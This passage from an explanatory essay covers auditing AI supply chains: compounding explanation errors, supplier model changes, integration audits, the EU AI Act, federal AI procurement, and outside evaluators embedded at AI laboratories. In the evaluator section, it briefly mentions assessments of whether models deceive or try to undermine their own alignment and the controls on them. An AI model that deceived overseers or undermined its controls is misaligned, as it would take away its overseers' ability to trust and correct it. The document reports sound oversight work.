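Publishing the model's weights would let the firm examine the model, but the office still couldn't see the instructions the firm gives the model or the filters around it.

### Errors and choices that pass along the chain

Organisations that can't inspect each other's components have to rely on what the others tell them. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects explanations of decisions, specifically those that estimate how much a small change in each input would change the result. An employer whose hiring tool contains several suppliers' models would have to query all of them many times to calculate this directly, so it multiplies the suppliers' estimates together instead.

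Suppose the output of one supplier's model rises by 2 for each extra point on a test, and the score from a second supplier's model rises by 3 for each unit of that output. The final score then rises by 6 per test point. If each supplier overstates its figure by 10%, the combined figure is 21% too high. With five models, each overstated by 10%, it would be 61% too high.

Hopkins and colleagues proved that random errors in the suppliers' estimates can also compound exponentially as the chain gets longer. They then built chains of small neural networks on artificial data. When the chains were longer or each model had more suppliers, the combined explanations differed more from those calculated on the whole system. A rejected applicant who followed a combined explanation would also have had to change more to get a different decision.

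If the benefits office has to explain its picks, it should calculate the explanations on the whole system, which can take hundreds or thousands of queries per decision. At one cent each, 1,000 queries would cost €10, which may be reasonable for an appeal but not for every claim.

A supplier's design choices can also limit what its customers can achieve. Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 image classifiers to distinguish water birds from land birds, treating the photograph's background as a protected characteristic. They trained base models with fairness constraints of different strengths, then retrained only the last layer of each, as a customer might. The stronger the base model's constraint, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the retrained model. The customer's own fairness constraint had less effect than the supplier's.

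The retrained models did not automatically inherit the base model's fairness. A customer could undo the supplier's constraint, but would then do less well on its other goals. Customers who can retrain more than the last layer may have more freedom. An auditor should not treat the laboratory's fairness results as evidence about the firm's document reader.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the laboratory releases a version that reads documents more accurately but returns the after-tax figure when a payslip shows income before and after tax. The laboratory's test scores rise, but the risk model starts receiving the wrong kind of income. If the firm noticed, it could fix this by rewriting its instructions. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that a customer can't always reverse a supplier's change. If the new version refused to read bank statements at all, the firm might have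 to find another supplier.

A supplier can also withdraw the model altogether. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

The firm can reduce these risks by using a fixed version of the model, if the laboratory offers one, and repeating its tests before switching to another version. Rerunning the same claims every week would also reveal a large change, but possibly after it had affected real claimants.

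### A review of integration audits

Davis and colleagues also reviewed what researchers have written about auditing the connections between parts of AI systems. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58 that looked beyond the model to how components or systems interact. These audits examined integration in three places:

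| Place | Example | Who is usually involved |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors | Developers |
| Between a system and its surroundings | How physicians use a diagnostic tool's recommendations when deciding whom to treat first | Domain experts and users |
| Between AI systems | How a commercial language model's summaries of patient records feed into another system's risk predictions | Managers and policymakers |

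The review found little work on the connection between AI systems, which matters most when the parts have different owners. Fewer than 30% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and those that did usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's use of it separately. Suppliers and integrators rarely worked together to trace risks along the whole chain.

Auditors often lacked the access they needed to test a whole system. In an audit of AI development at AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied models and training data, which limited what the company and its auditors could check. Another audit, of the hiring platform Pymetrics, covered only one product because the auditors couldn't get access to the others.

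The documents named 33 qualities to assess, with an average of seven per document. The table shows the five most common and the three specific to integration.

| Quality | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | 69% |
| Transparency | 57% |
| Robustness | 48% |
| Accountability | 48% |
| Absence of bias | 45% |
| Compatibility: whether the connections between parts work properly | 10% |
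| Completeness: whether a process has everything it needs | 9% |
| Oversight: whether someone has clear authority over decisions | 7% |

The last three percentages represent six, five and four documents. At the benefits office, a compatibility check would compare the income the reader sends with the income the risk model expects. A completeness check might determine whether the test included every type of payslip. An oversight check would establish whether the caseworker can overrule the software.

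Many documents also presented a model's metrics as the system's performance. In one audit of AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, researchers measured only properties of the model, such as sensitivity.

### The comparison with aerospace

Davis and colleagues compare these audits with those in aerospace, where integration audits date from the 1960s. Aerospace certification requires an independent outside auditor and a traceable process that follows a standard. The evidence must also come from the same level as the risk, so a risk to the whole aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft.

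The review selected the 58 documents because they met the last condition, but they mostly failed the other two. Most had no independent external auditor, and more than half did not specify who the auditor was. Nearly three quarters relied on internal auditing. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

The review uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show how serious integration failures can be. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Davis and colleagues, the two main failures were that Boeing had changed how the control software worked with the aircraft without adequate review, and that pilots had not learned how to counter the resulting errors.

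These crashes happened in an industry with mandatory audits, so they also show that such audits can fail. The case is probably most useful as a warning about late changes. If the laboratory updates its model after the benefits office has tested the software, the office has a similar problem, because its approval was for the earlier version.

The comparison is also imperfect because an aircraft manufacturer can make test records a condition of buying a part, while a small software firm has little influence over a large AI laboratory. Adopting aerospace standards would not help the firm much unless the law required the laboratory to give auditors access.

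The review's figures describe research better than they describe commercial practice. Nearly two thirds of the documents proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The search covered mainly academic sources in English, so it may have missed companies' own audits. It also ended in 2024, before the arrangements that gave outside evaluators more access to AI laboratories.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

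The EU AI Act divides duties according to what each organisation supplies. The laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose model, so Article 53 requires it to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. As the provider of a high-risk system, the software firm must test the system, document it and declare its accuracy once those duties apply. The firm is therefore responsible for a system whose main component it may know only from the laboratory's documents.

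This division is reasonable for testing, because the laboratory can't test every use of its model. It probably doesn't know how well the model reads handwritten payslips from small bakeries, and the firm can find out. But if the results are poor, the firm may need information that isn't in the documentation.

Davis and colleagues also find it unclear how much an integrator can modify a model before taking on further legal obligations. If the firm retrained the laboratory's model on payslips, it might not know which duties it had acquired. They report that only two duties apply directly to general-purpose systems, as opposed to models: marking output as artificially generated and cooperating with the authorities. They also criticise the Act for giving little guidance on where in a system an audit should take place and who should take part.

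### What a public buyer can demand

Where the law doesn't give a buyer access, the buyer can ask for it in the contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four US federal agencies. The purchases were not a random sample, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Two of the cases come from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters. The contract did not allow FEMA to require further testing from the vendor after the purchase. FEMA also bought a tool that assesses damage from aerial images but did not obtain the necessary data rights, so it could not share the results with federal and state partners.

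The Defense Department's Maven system, which looks for potential targets in images, started without well-defined requirements. Officials found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and are now adding metrics and performance requirements to later contracts. A vendor also added a chatbot to maintenance software that the General Services Administration (GSA) was buying, without any GSA requirement for one. No one can verify such a feature until someone decides what it is supposed to do.

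Federal guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to test AI before they buy it and to monitor it afterwards. For independent tests, agencies should use data that the vendor can't access and that resembles the data the system handles in use. At the benefits office, this would rule out a test with hand-typed incomes.

The office could ask the software firm for these terms:

| Contract term | What the office could do with it |
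|---|---|
| Recall of at least 75% and a false positive rate of at most 5% on the office's own scans | Reject software that performs well only on the firm's samples |
| The right to test before purchase and after every update | Find new faults before relying on a new version |
| Access to the incomes that the reader extracts | Find out whether the reader or the risk model caused an error |
| Sixty days' notice of any change to the model | Repeat the test before the change affects claimants |
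| The right to share test results | Let auditors and other offices check them |

The firm can promise 60 days' notice only if the laboratory gives it at least that much. Each contract in the chain therefore needs a similar notice term, and a small firm may not be able to get one. Large buyers can do more. GSA, for example, runs a series of tests on leading models over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their higher prices.

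Agencies could also learn from each other, but GAO found that the four it studied did not systematically record lessons from their purchases. FEMA officials had noticed that the damage tool had difficulty distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document these concerns for colleagues who might use the same contract. All four agencies agreed to GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons.

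### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In late 2026, two laboratories gave outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions.

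These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had extensive non-public data, shows why access matters. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

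On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In September, OpenAI had already asked that assessors allow time to fix problems before publishing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

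Two of the assessors have described their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will examine training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. They want to know whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would help readers judge how much its conclusions cover. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

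*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that safety researchers said the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access.

These projects concern the laboratories' own models and safety practices. They do not give evaluators access to other companies' systems, and a laboratory could not grant that access alone. An evaluator at OpenAI who wanted to test the benefits office's claims process would need permission from the office and the software firm. The evaluator's findings could still help the office and the firm, for example by revealing a weakness in the model that they should test for.

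An auditor may not even know which systems contain a particular model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that the links between organisations in AI development are still poorly understood. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that model providers should disclose who uses their models and in what fields, because suppliers and customers can otherwise blame each other for discrimination. A provider might reasonably object to publishing its customer list, but it could give the list to a regulator in confidence.

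### The case against wider access

Security is the most serious objection. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that revealing a system's safety instructions could help attackers design ways around them. Anthropic withholds some safety information from the public because malicious actors could use it. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they apply less to a few vetted auditors working on secure equipment. Each additional person with access still increases the risk of a leak, so auditors should get only the information they need to answer their questions.

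Access also costs money, because the laboratory has to provide secure workspaces and engineers to answer questions. It couldn't host a separate auditor for every customer, but it could pay for one thorough audit of the model and share the results with all of them. Each customer would still have to test its own system, but wouldn't need to repeat the work on the model.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train their models. Davis and colleagues reply that auditors in other industries get access even though those industries have intellectual property too. Medical device regulators, for example, have full access to the systems they audit under a shared international programme.

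An auditor can also trace many faults without seeing any trade secrets. Suppose the office reruns its 140 wrongly sorted claims with the correct incomes and finds that the reader caused 50 of the errors. The firm then runs the scans for those 50 claims through the laboratory's previous model, and 35 come out right. The model update probably caused those 35 errors, although the firm's instructions may have suited the old version better. This test doesn't require the laboratory to reveal its weights or the firm to reveal its instructions. The laboratory does have to keep the previous version available, so the firm should get a written promise of access before it needs to run the test.
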